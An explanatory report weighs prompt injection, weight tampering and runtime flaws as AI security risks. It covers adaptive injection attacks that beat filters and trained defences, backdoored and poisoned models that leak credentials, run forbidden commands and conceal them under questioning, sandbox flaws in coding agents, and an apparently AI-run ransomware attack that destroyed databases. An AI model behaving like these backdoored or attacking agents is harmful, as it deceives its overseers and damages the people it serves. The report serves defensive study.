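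Nasr and colleagues' main automated method against agents was trial and error. One language model wrote several candidate texts, and a program planted them in material for the defended agent and recorded what happened. A second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10. The program then showed the first model a selection of earlier attempts, with their grades, and asked for improvements. When the defence was a filter, the attacker could also see the filter's confidence that each text was hostile. The researchers allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power it would take.

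Two of the defences rely on wording. Spotlighting puts markers in the input to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates against them rose from as low as 1% with the fixed attacks to above 95% with the adaptive ones. The rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

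MELON, a cleverer defence, runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent still takes the same action, MELON attributes it to the retrieved text. The automated attack beat this defence 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked. When the researchers supplied that information, the attack found texts that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

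Many of the successful texts were bland. Some presented the attacker's goal as routine company policy, or as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. A filter that blocked all such messages would also block much ordinary office email. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers.

They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who collectively beat every challenge, though most individual attempts failed. With Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching or a filter called PromptGuard in place, between 3% and 44% of submissions succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.2% to 1.3% against OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Adding a defence often made no visible difference, and some success rates were higher with one than without. These averages are a poor guide to how expert attackers would do, since many participants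 were beginners or submitted the same thing repeatedly. Still, they suggest that developers could gain more by training a better model than by adding these defences to a weak one.

### The 2026 models

Developers have since reported large improvements in the models themselves. They publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that come with new models. News coverage often quotes a single percentage from these results, but that figure depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and what the agent is doing.

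Some of the most useful figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm whose tests both Anthropic and OpenAI use. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes newer ones from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 on two kinds of task. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give results for OpenAI's models from GPT-Red, the company's own automated attacker.

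| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, earlier test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
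| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect injection | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
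| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect injection | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |

How secure a model is depends on its task, as the figures for Opus 4.6 show. The model withstood every attack in a restricted coding task, but when it operated a computer through its screen, attacks usually succeeded within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards helped with computer use, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded eventually.

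Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*. In that case, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, this formula gives 38% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, so early attempts succeed in the easy ones and many later attempts are made in situations where attacks rarely succeed.

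The same formula is useful for checking very small success rates. At 0.21% per attempt, OpenAI's figure for Astra, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. The true chance in 1,000 attempts could be much lower if the successes cluster as they did for Opus 4.5, or higher if the attacker learns from failures. Real attackers usually can't watch a victim's assistant respond, but they can often buy the same product and practise on their own account. David C hopes that defenders will notice failed attempts while an attacker is refining an attack, but that won't help the victim if the failures all happen on the attacker's account, where only the product's provider could see them.

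Even so, newer models have improved substantially. On the same outside firm's test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. OpenAI measured a success rate about 18 times lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result deserves more caution because OpenAI both trained and tested Astra against GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues note that training against an attacker that keeps improving has made models in other areas of machine learning more robust, but only to the kinds of attack covered in training.

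The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result, with no successful attacks on Anthropic's browser agent in 129 scenarios. The headline is too optimistic. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they aren't, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Attackers will also look for situations that Anthropic didn't test. The same article notes that OpenAI acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

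Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's old and new models. According to a VentureBeat summary, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 included tests by outside organisations, whereas OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 relied on an internal test of agents connected to other services. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models do too well on it. On Gray Swan's test, attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Among older models tested on a separate benchmark, LivePI, attacks also succeeded least often against Anthropic's. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) gives success rates of 10.7% for Opus 4.6, 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

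OpenAI also found that about 0.05% of attacks succeeded when a user tried to override GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions directly. The rate was about 75 times as high when the hostile instructions were in material that the model read for a task. The models have become very good at resisting attacks from their users but are noticeably worse at resisting instructions in strangers' documents. The case for putting prompt injection first rests on this second weakness.

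### Hostile text on the public web

Laboratory tests can't show whether criminals are attempting prompt injection. Google (2026) looked for evidence of attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Its researchers first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as instructions addressed to any AI reading the page. They then used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each suspicious passage and checked the results by hand. Most of the first search's results were harmless writing about prompt injection, including research papers and security articles.

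The real injections were mostly unimpressive. Some website owners told visiting AI assistants to change their tone, and others told them to recommend the owner's business. One site tried to lure unwanted AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It also found commands meant to delete all the files on a user's computer, but thought them unlikely to work. Google did not see significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

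Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The increase may be small in absolute terms, although people often quote it as a sign of a growing threat. Google doesn't say how many malicious pages there were, and a rise from 50 pages to 66 would also be 32%. The scan counted planted text, so it can't show whether any AI system read or obeyed it.

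The scan could also have missed the most serious attacks. Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login, including most social media, and a search for familiar phrases won't find attacks that avoid them. The scan would have missed EchoLeak for both reasons, since it used a private email and careful wording. Criminals who want a company's data also have little reason to put their attack on a public web page.

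The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search and was somewhat more worried. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites, which suggests that people are sharing tools and not just experimenting alone. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

### The shortage of victims

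The biggest weakness in the case for putting prompt injection first is that demonstrations far outnumber confirmed attacks that did damage. OWASP ranked prompt injection first again in its August 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, but acknowledges that it would not reach the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

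OWASP replies that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so few clean examples reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This may be partly right, because companies rarely announce attacks that they stopped. But companies also fight password theft hard, and stolen passwords still appear often in breach reports. The reply also seems to conflict with the claim that nobody can reliably defend a model, because if security teams are holding the attacks off, they must have a defence that works fairly well.

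The two claims can both be true if the teams succeed by limiting what the model can do after an injection succeeds, or by keeping it away from sensitive work. The lack of incidents would then be partly a result of caution, and weak evidence of what will happen to companies that give their agents more freedom.

A better reply is that victims may not know what happened to them. Someone who lost a file through EchoLeak would have seen a broken image at most. To trace the loss, an investigator would need a record of everything the assistant read and wrote, perhaps months earlier. David C advises organisations to consider keeping such records. Organisations without them may learn that data leaked but never how. If an injection leads to a corrupted package, the incident may also be classified as a supply chain attack.

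Advocates can also argue that prompt injection is still at an early stage. David C points out that researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the flaw. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software. He also warns against comparing the two flaws, but that warning concerns the technical fix, while this comparison is about how businesses adopt a technology before they learn to secure it.

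Google's researchers expect prompt injection attacks to grow for a related reason. Until recently, attackers had little to gain because a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful task reliably. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can now use agents of their own to reduce the work. This forecast is plausible, but the latest models' resistance to these attacks could limit the growth. If developers can repeat the kind of improvement that OpenAI reports between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and it holds up against attackers who adapt, many criminals may find it easier to keep stealing passwords.

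## The case for putting weight tampering first

Developers have trained recent models to resist instructions hidden in emails and web pages. That training is little help if an attacker has altered the model itself, because the model can then misbehave without any hostile text. People who put weight tampering first argue that it can last for years, spread with every copy of the model and go undetected in careful testing, though they rarely claim that it is common.

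### Code in the file and behaviour in the weights

A downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways that people often confuse. The file may contain code that runs when a program loads it, or the model may have learned harmful behaviour that appears when somebody uses it.

The first danger comes mainly from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, some of which can call Python functions. An attacker can add instructions that download and start a program. If the company with the coding agent loaded such a file, the attacker's program would run on its server before the model produced any output, and the model might still work normally afterward.

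Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a large public repository, in early 2024, and that attackers were still exploiting the same weakness there a year later. They blame a community that cares more about model performance than security. Unsafe formats also stay in use after safer ones are introduced. Keras, a popular library for building models, added a safe mode to stop hidden code from running, but it still loads files from older versions in the old way.

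The safetensors format removes this danger. A safetensors file contains a description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, so the loading program has nothing to execute.

The safetensors format doesn't remove the second danger, because a backdoor can be in the weights themselves. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, argue that many companies wrongly treat a safetensors file as safe to use because it is safe to open. A file scanner looks for suspicious instructions, and a backdoored model in this format has none. It has the same arrangement of weights as a clean model, with somewhat different values. Legitimate fine-tuning (further training on a small set of new examples) also changes the values, so a difference alone doesn't prove tampering. A publisher's digital signature would only show who released the file.

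The malicious files on Hugging Face are ordinary malware, and they harm people in much the same way as the corrupted packages TeamPCP published. They are good evidence that criminals use model repositories, but they don't show that anyone is hiding behaviour in weights.

### How a backdoor is made

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to bring its outputs closer to those in many examples. To make a backdoor, an attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. The other examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The attacker can plant the trigger examples in data that somebody else will train on, which is called data poisoning, or fine-tune a finished model on them and distribute the resulting model.

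Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with images in *BadNets* (2017). In an example that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a poisoned model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it.

Hubinger and colleagues did something similar with language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their models behaved helpfully during evaluation but turned harmful in certain contexts, such as when the system prompt gave a particular year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) emphasises that such a trigger looks entirely innocent, unlike the odd strings of characters used in earlier work. The harmful behaviour survived three kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to handle them properly.

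Researchers have since moved from harmful text to harmful actions. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a 2026 date in the system prompt and an extra command that sent credentials to the attacker. The agent gave users the same answers whatever the date. According to Haryati and Zychlinski, it also ran the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests once the date reached the chosen year.

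Ordinary testing misses these backdoors because it measures how well a model does normal work. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents with backdoors that respond to combinations of two or three words, and their scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. A tester who suspects a backdoor can't simply guess the trigger, because even if they knew it was ten random letters, they would have about 141 trillion possibilities to try.

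Word combinations are riskier triggers for the attacker, because harmless requests sometimes set them off. In the same experiments, 0.1 to 0.3% of 5,000 ordinary requests did so, or roughly 5 to 15. Someone who recorded every action the agent took during those requests would have a good chance of noticing, but someone who only graded its answers probably wouldn't.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

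Large models learn mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. The team, which included people from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary document, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.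 Producing gibberish is harmless, and researchers can measure it in a model that hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They took a rise of 50 as evidence that the trigger had noticeably damaged the output, and the successful backdoors raised perplexity by more than 200.

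For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One earlier study assumed the attacker controlled 0.1%, which for this model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length. A single person could easily publish 250 web pages, but the developer would have to collect those pages and fail to filter them out.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the team taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference to the second backdoor. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Mercor, the start-up affected by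 the LiteLLM attack, recruits such contractors, although the reports of its breach concern data that was stolen, not altered.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. It points out that the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's leading models, and that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing a file without the user noticing. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy paper on backdoors in government AI, draw a much broader conclusion. They take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size.

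Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors did survive safety training, but they had inserted them after the main training, so neither result shows whether a backdoor from poisoned web pages would survive. The most useful result from Souly and colleagues' experiment is that the size of a training set alone doesn't protect a model.

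### A model that steals credentials

Haryati and Zychlinski work for JFrog, which sells software supply chain security. They took Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and fine-tuned it to steal. Training took about three hours on one Apple computer and produced an adapter, a small file of changes to the model's weights. People commonly share adapters.

If the altered model has a tool for running commands, it starts a conversation by reading a secret from its environment. It sends the secret out through a basic network service that most sandboxes, the closed-off spaces meant to contain an agent's actions, leave open. It then answers the user's question normally. The experiment used fake secrets.

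The model was tested under 45 conditions, which combined five tool-use formats with nine setups. In 25 conditions, it was supposed to leak the secret. In the other 20, something was missing, such as the secret, the network or the tool, and the model was supposed to fail quietly or do nothing. It behaved as designed in all 45. In a stricter test, a firewall blocked all traffic except to the service the model used, and the secret still got out in five of six formats.

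The tampered model ran its command in all 20 trials in which the system prompt forbade this kind of behaviour, and it never revealed what it had run in ten trials of direct questioning. It passed all 12 of the researchers' ordinary chat and coding tasks, while the original model passed 11, so a user would have had no reason to complain about quality.

Haryati and Zychlinski write that every download of such a model is a compromise, which contradicts their own list of conditions. The victim must let the model run commands without approval, leave a secret where the model can find it, and allow unrestricted use of the network service. When the researchers restricted that service to approved destinations, the secret didn't leak. The model also issued an identical command every time, which a defender could search for in the agent's log. The researchers tested only one small model, so the attack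 might not be as reliable on others.

This backdoor activates the first time anyone uses the model as an agent, so the attacker never has to contact the victim. But it would also activate for any tester who gave the model a command tool and a fake secret. Testers would be much less likely to find a backdoor activated by a secret phrase, but the attacker would then have to get that phrase into the input of the victim's model, perhaps by email. That requires the same access as prompt injection, although the phrase could look harmless and pass any filter that searches for instructions.

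### The patient attacker

Weight tampering makes the most sense for an attacker who can wait. A backdoor can remain unused until the attacker needs it, whereas a stolen password has to be used before its owner changes it, and destroying a stored model reveals the attack immediately. The backdoor is copied along with the weights, including to backup servers and customers, and it may survive if the model is fine-tuned for another purpose. The attacker doesn't need continued access to any of these places.

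Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this argument with a fictional attack in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several engineers at an AI company and study how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filters. The company's next coding model usually writes sound code, but adds subtle security flaws when it detects signs of American software. Banks and government agencies install the flawed code. The company discovers the backdoor nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which code from those months is safe.

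The scenario depends on several things going right for the attackers, but it shows why recovery could be difficult. An AI company could withdraw a backdoored model from all its customers at once, much as Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but that wouldn't repair the software the model had already written. Investigators would struggle to find the planted flaws, because they would look like the mistakes that coding models make anyway.

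An insider could skip most of these steps, because someone who prepares training data or runs training jobs already has the access that the fictional officers had to steal. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the main threats, along with states, terrorist groups and AI agents that pursue their own goals. They worry most about "secret loyalties", which would lead a model to work for an attacker in many situations without a trigger. They acknowledge that current models aren't capable enough for this, and that states are unlikely to bother degrading rivals' models at present.

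The argument is strongest for leading AI companies and the governments that depend on them. A small company has less reason to expect a patient, well-funded attacker. A criminal who wants its publishing credential can get it by corrupting a package, as the LiteLLM attack showed, which is easier than persuading the company to switch to a different model.

### Whether anyone has done it

Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks are already happening. Their example is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher who planted text in public code repositories. They report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text in 2025, and that users could then get past the model's safety restrictions.

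If this account is right, one person with no special access influenced a major model through its training data. But Pliny co-wrote the article that Banerjee and Aarne cite, and DeepSeek hasn't published R1's training data, so outsiders can't easily check whether the planted text caused the behaviour. The result was also a kind of jailbreak, which helped users who wanted to break the model's rules, and Banerjee and Aarne don't name anyone it harmed. If they had known of a case with a victim, they would presumably have led with it.

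The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, saying that nobody has established whether tampering with a model during its development is feasible in practice. In experiments, researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Some expect more capable models to pursue more sophisticated objectives that are harder to detect, and worry that this could give an individual or small group covert influence over very capable systems. Others think security measures will be enough to prevent it.

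The report came out in February 2026, before the papers on SilentCall and Model-as-a-Trojan. Those papers are strong evidence that someone can cheaply build a working backdoor and offer it for download. But neither team got a backdoor into a model that another developer was training, which is the step the report calls unproven. To do that with a widely used model, an attacker has to get past data filters, access controls and further training without being able to test the finished model first.

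These obstacles give researchers who trust security measures their best argument. An AI company can limit who may change its training data, keep records that employees can't alter, and trace where the data came from. Most of this is familiar security work that doesn't require understanding what individual weights do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend much the same measures, but they consider all of them badly underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay for them without government help. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether companies will provide protection in time than about whether it is possible.

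### Looking for backdoors

If these measures fail, or if a company downloads a model from an unknown source, someone has to find any backdoor in the finished model. Researchers have made progress on this in 2026, mostly with small models.

Some methods examine the model before anyone uses it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still get all 13 right about 5% of the time.

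*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and looks for changes larger than those in clean models. It caught every backdoor in the study, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models. Those two had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much the weights move at each step. After the researchers rescaled the measurements, the method flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. The original false-alarm rate had come entirely from models trained in one way, but models on a public repository come from thousands of people with different habits. For one of the three model families, the researchers had only one clean model to set the threshold with.

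False alarms matter a great deal when backdoors are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the 100,000 models in a repository are backdoored. A scanner that catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 2% of clean models would raise 88 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Somebody would have to investigate every alarm, probably by searching for triggers.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that could help with that search by finding prompts that resemble a trigger even when they don't set it off. For a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between vertical bars, the method ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest. An investigator would still have to work out the exact trigger, but could start from those phrases.

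Other methods check the model while it runs. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small "draft" model that predicts the main model's next words, which many companies already run to speed up their systems. When a backdoor is triggered, the main model starts producing words that the draft model didn't predict. The method missed only 0 to 0.3% of triggered requests, and its false alarms came mostly from short answers. It may fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, which could happen if a company downloads both models from the same attacker.

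For agents, a monitor can check each command before it runs. Haryati and Zychlinski report that one such monitor caught every SilentCall backdoor tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1.73%. If that rate applies to each command, an agent that runs 500 commands a day would trigger about nine false alarms. A bank might tolerate that, but it would annoy most programmers. The monitor's great advantage is that it requires no information about the weights. A company that uses a model over the internet can't inspect the weights and has to trust the developer to do it.

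These detection rates come mostly from backdoors that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested. Nasr and colleagues showed that defences against prompt injection did badly once attackers adapted to them. Someone making a backdoor could adapt in the same way, by running a public scanner on their own model and retraining the model until it passed.

After that, however, the defender has an advantage that doesn't exist with prompt injection. Souly and colleagues point out that the poisoner has to act first, and the defender can study the data and the trained model afterwards. Someone attacking an email assistant can rewrite the email after every failure, but the weights of a model that people have already downloaded don't change. A better scanner released next year can find a backdoor planted today, provided that somebody has kept a copy of the model and scans it again.

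## The case for putting runtime weaknesses first

The case for putting runtime weaknesses first is that most intruders don't need AI-specific techniques, because the software around a model has the same faults as other software. Owners leave services without passwords, put off installing patches and store credentials where any program can read them. Scanning a model for backdoors doesn't protect a server that has been left open to the internet. The second reason is that giving an agent more permissions than it needs increases the damage from any attack or mistake.

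Smith and Ingram, who make the first half of this argument, have no product to sell. Most of the recent cases come from vendors, including Sysdig and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell tools for monitoring or protecting running systems.

### Flaws in the tools around the model

Many companies build AI applications with workflow tools, which let a developer connect models, databases and other services by dragging boxes on a screen. The server that runs such a tool usually needs credentials for everything it connects to, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

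One of these tools, Flowise, lets users connect an agent to an outside MCP server by entering settings. NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that Flowise 3.0.5 ran part of those settings as program code without checking it. Anyone who could submit settings could therefore run commands on the server running Flowise, with all of Flowise's permissions. The attack doesn't involve the model, so training the model to resist hostile text wouldn't prevent it.

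As with SQL injection, programmers know the fix, which is to read the settings as data and never run them as code. Flowise's developers released a patched version, 3.0.6, in September 2025.

More than six months later, the security company VulnCheck first saw someone try to exploit the flaw. VulnCheck also found 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers on the public internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs*. An attacker could reach all of them, but nobody knows how many still ran a vulnerable version. According to Flowise's own advisory, an attacker also needs a credential called an API token, so an unpatched server isn't open to everybody. The first attempts all came from one internet address, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*, so one person could have made them all.

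Still, this was the third Flowise flaw that attackers had used. Researchers have since found more flaws in the same feature, and NVD's *CVE-2026-56274* lists every version before 3.1.2 as affected. A company that installed the September 2025 patch and then stopped updating would be vulnerable again.

### JADEPUFFER

The best-documented attack through a workflow tool exploited Langflow, which does much the same job as Flowise. Older versions of Langflow have a web address that runs any Python code sent to it, without requiring a login. Langflow's developers fixed this in version 1.3.0. In May 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

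In late June 2026, more than a year after that warning, an attacker used the flaw to take over a Langflow server. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) gives the attacker that name and argues that a language model ran the attack from start to finish. Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, points out that the attacker's code was full of comments explaining its choices, and that the attacker diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds.

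The agent first searched the Langflow server for credentials, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI providers, and copied Langflow's database. It then tried default passwords on neighbouring services and got into a file store, where it found another service's credentials.

Its main target was a different machine, which hosted a company's production database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for the company's other services. The database accepted connections from the internet. The agent logged in as the database's administrator, encrypted all 1,342 Nacos settings, deleted the originals, and then deleted entire databases. It left a ransom note, but it had displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the settings by paying. According to a comment in the code, the agent had already copied the data elsewhere, but Clark found no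 evidence of this.

Clark doesn't know where the agent got the administrator's password. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* infers that a person had stolen it earlier, and quotes Clark saying that a human chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports that a colleague thinks this human looks distinctly unskilled. Clark also blames the victim for leaving a default signing key in Nacos, which lets anyone forge a login. His own account contradicts this, because the agent gave up on forging logins when it found that the owner had changed the key. The attack depended on the exposed database and the stolen password.

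### Whether the attacker destroyed a trained model

In July the attacker returned to the same Langflow server with a new program, ENCFORGE, which encrypts files for ransom. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, found about 180 file types on its target list. They include most formats for model weights, such as safetensors, as well as training data and the indexes that assistants use to search documents. ENCFORGE's help text suggests adding fine-tuning adapters to the list, so whoever wrote it evidently intended to target AI companies.

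Langflow was running in a container, which should have kept an intruder away from the rest of the machine. But someone had given the container access to the software that manages all the containers, which Clark equates with full control of the machine. After an attempt to download ENCFORGE failed, the agent wrote and revised scripts for five minutes and 24 seconds until one worked. It did a trial run and then started encrypting.

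Some reports say that ENCFORGE destroyed AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* says it "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass". Clark says only that a single run would do this where several models share storage. He doesn't report how many files ENCFORGE encrypted, or whether any of them was a model. The Hacker News (2026) more accurately describes the evidence as showing attempted encryption. Clark estimates that retraining a typical company's model would cost $75,000 to $500,000, but nobody is known to have paid this. A company with a recent backup would lose much less.

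The server may not have held a real model. Clark mentions that the attacker's agent understood text "planted" on the system, and that a stolen file was saved "inside the jail" and logged. The server was also still running the vulnerable version after Sysdig published its report on the first attack. This suggests that it was a decoy for studying attackers, although Clark doesn't say so. If it was, the file store with the default password was probably part of the decoy.

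JADEPUFFER is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The AI server was probably a decoy, and the victim company lost its data from an ordinary database. The attacks do show that criminals look for exposed AI tools, and that at least one has acquired ransomware designed for the systems these tools usually connect to.

Advice about patches also goes out of date quickly. Clark tells Langflow users to install version 1.3.0 or later. But The Hacker News reports that CISA has since listed two more Langflow flaws as exploited, and only version 1.9.1 fixes both.

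### When the sandbox has a hole

Even if a company patches its servers, the software that is supposed to contain its agents can have flaws. Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent, runs on the programmer's own computer. Its sandbox should let it change files only in the folder where the programmer started it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could instead treat a folder named by the model as the permitted one, so the model's output could let the agent change files and run commands elsewhere on the computer. The sandbox still blocked network access. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0 and in version 0.4.12 of the extension for code editors.

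Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a comparable problem. In one mode, the agent runs commands without asking if they are on a list the user has approved. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708*, some basic commands could run without being on the list. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run these commands and change settings that approved commands rely on, which could make a trusted command unsafe. Cursor fixed this in version 2.3.

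Neither flaw gives an outsider a way in on its own, because someone must first get hostile text in front of the agent, or the model must make a mistake of its own. The flaws matter because many people try to contain prompt injection by limiting what the agent can do, and a flaw in the code that enforces those limits can let the agent exceed them.

There is no sign that attackers have used either flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) shows that CISA recorded "none" under exploitation for the Cursor flaw, but CISA made that entry on the day the flaw became public. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) includes a public scoring system's forecast for the Codex flaw. In May 2026, the system put the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at 0.085%, or about 1 in 1,200. By then, most users had had eight months to update.

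### Why advisories are a poor count of attacks

People who worry about runtime weaknesses sometimes cite OWASP's count of security advisories for open AI agent projects. A security advisory is a notice that a program has a flaw, usually with a fix. Help Net Security gives the five highest totals: 57 for n8n (a workflow tool), 22 for Claude Code, 15 for AutoGPT, 13 for Dify and 11 for Roo-Code. Of the 53 projects OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents.

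The Codex and Cursor flaws each led to an advisory, but neither flaw is known to have harmed anyone. The number of advisories a project has also depends on how many people examine its code and whether its developers publish what they find, so a project with none may not have been examined. Claude Code may have more advisories than a rival because it has more flaws, or because Anthropic and outside researchers look harder for them.

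The count is also a poor guide to where attacks happen. Attackers have exploited at least three flaws each in Flowise and Langflow, neither of which is among the five. The advisories do show that agent software has plenty of ordinary bugs and that keeping up with the fixes is a lot of work. Seven of the projects OWASP surveyed release updates at least once a day.

### Token jacking

Some thieves want only the computing power. A program identifies itself to an AI model provider with a key, and the provider bills the key's owner for each token of text. Many providers don't limit how much an account can use. Unit 42, the research and incident response arm of Palo Alto Networks, calls the theft of these keys "token jacking".

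Much of the demand comes from "transfer stations", which resell access to expensive models at a fraction of the normal price. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces. Their customers include programmers who want a lower price and people in places where providers restrict their service. Resellers would lose money if they bought access at full price and sold it at a discount, so many use stolen keys.

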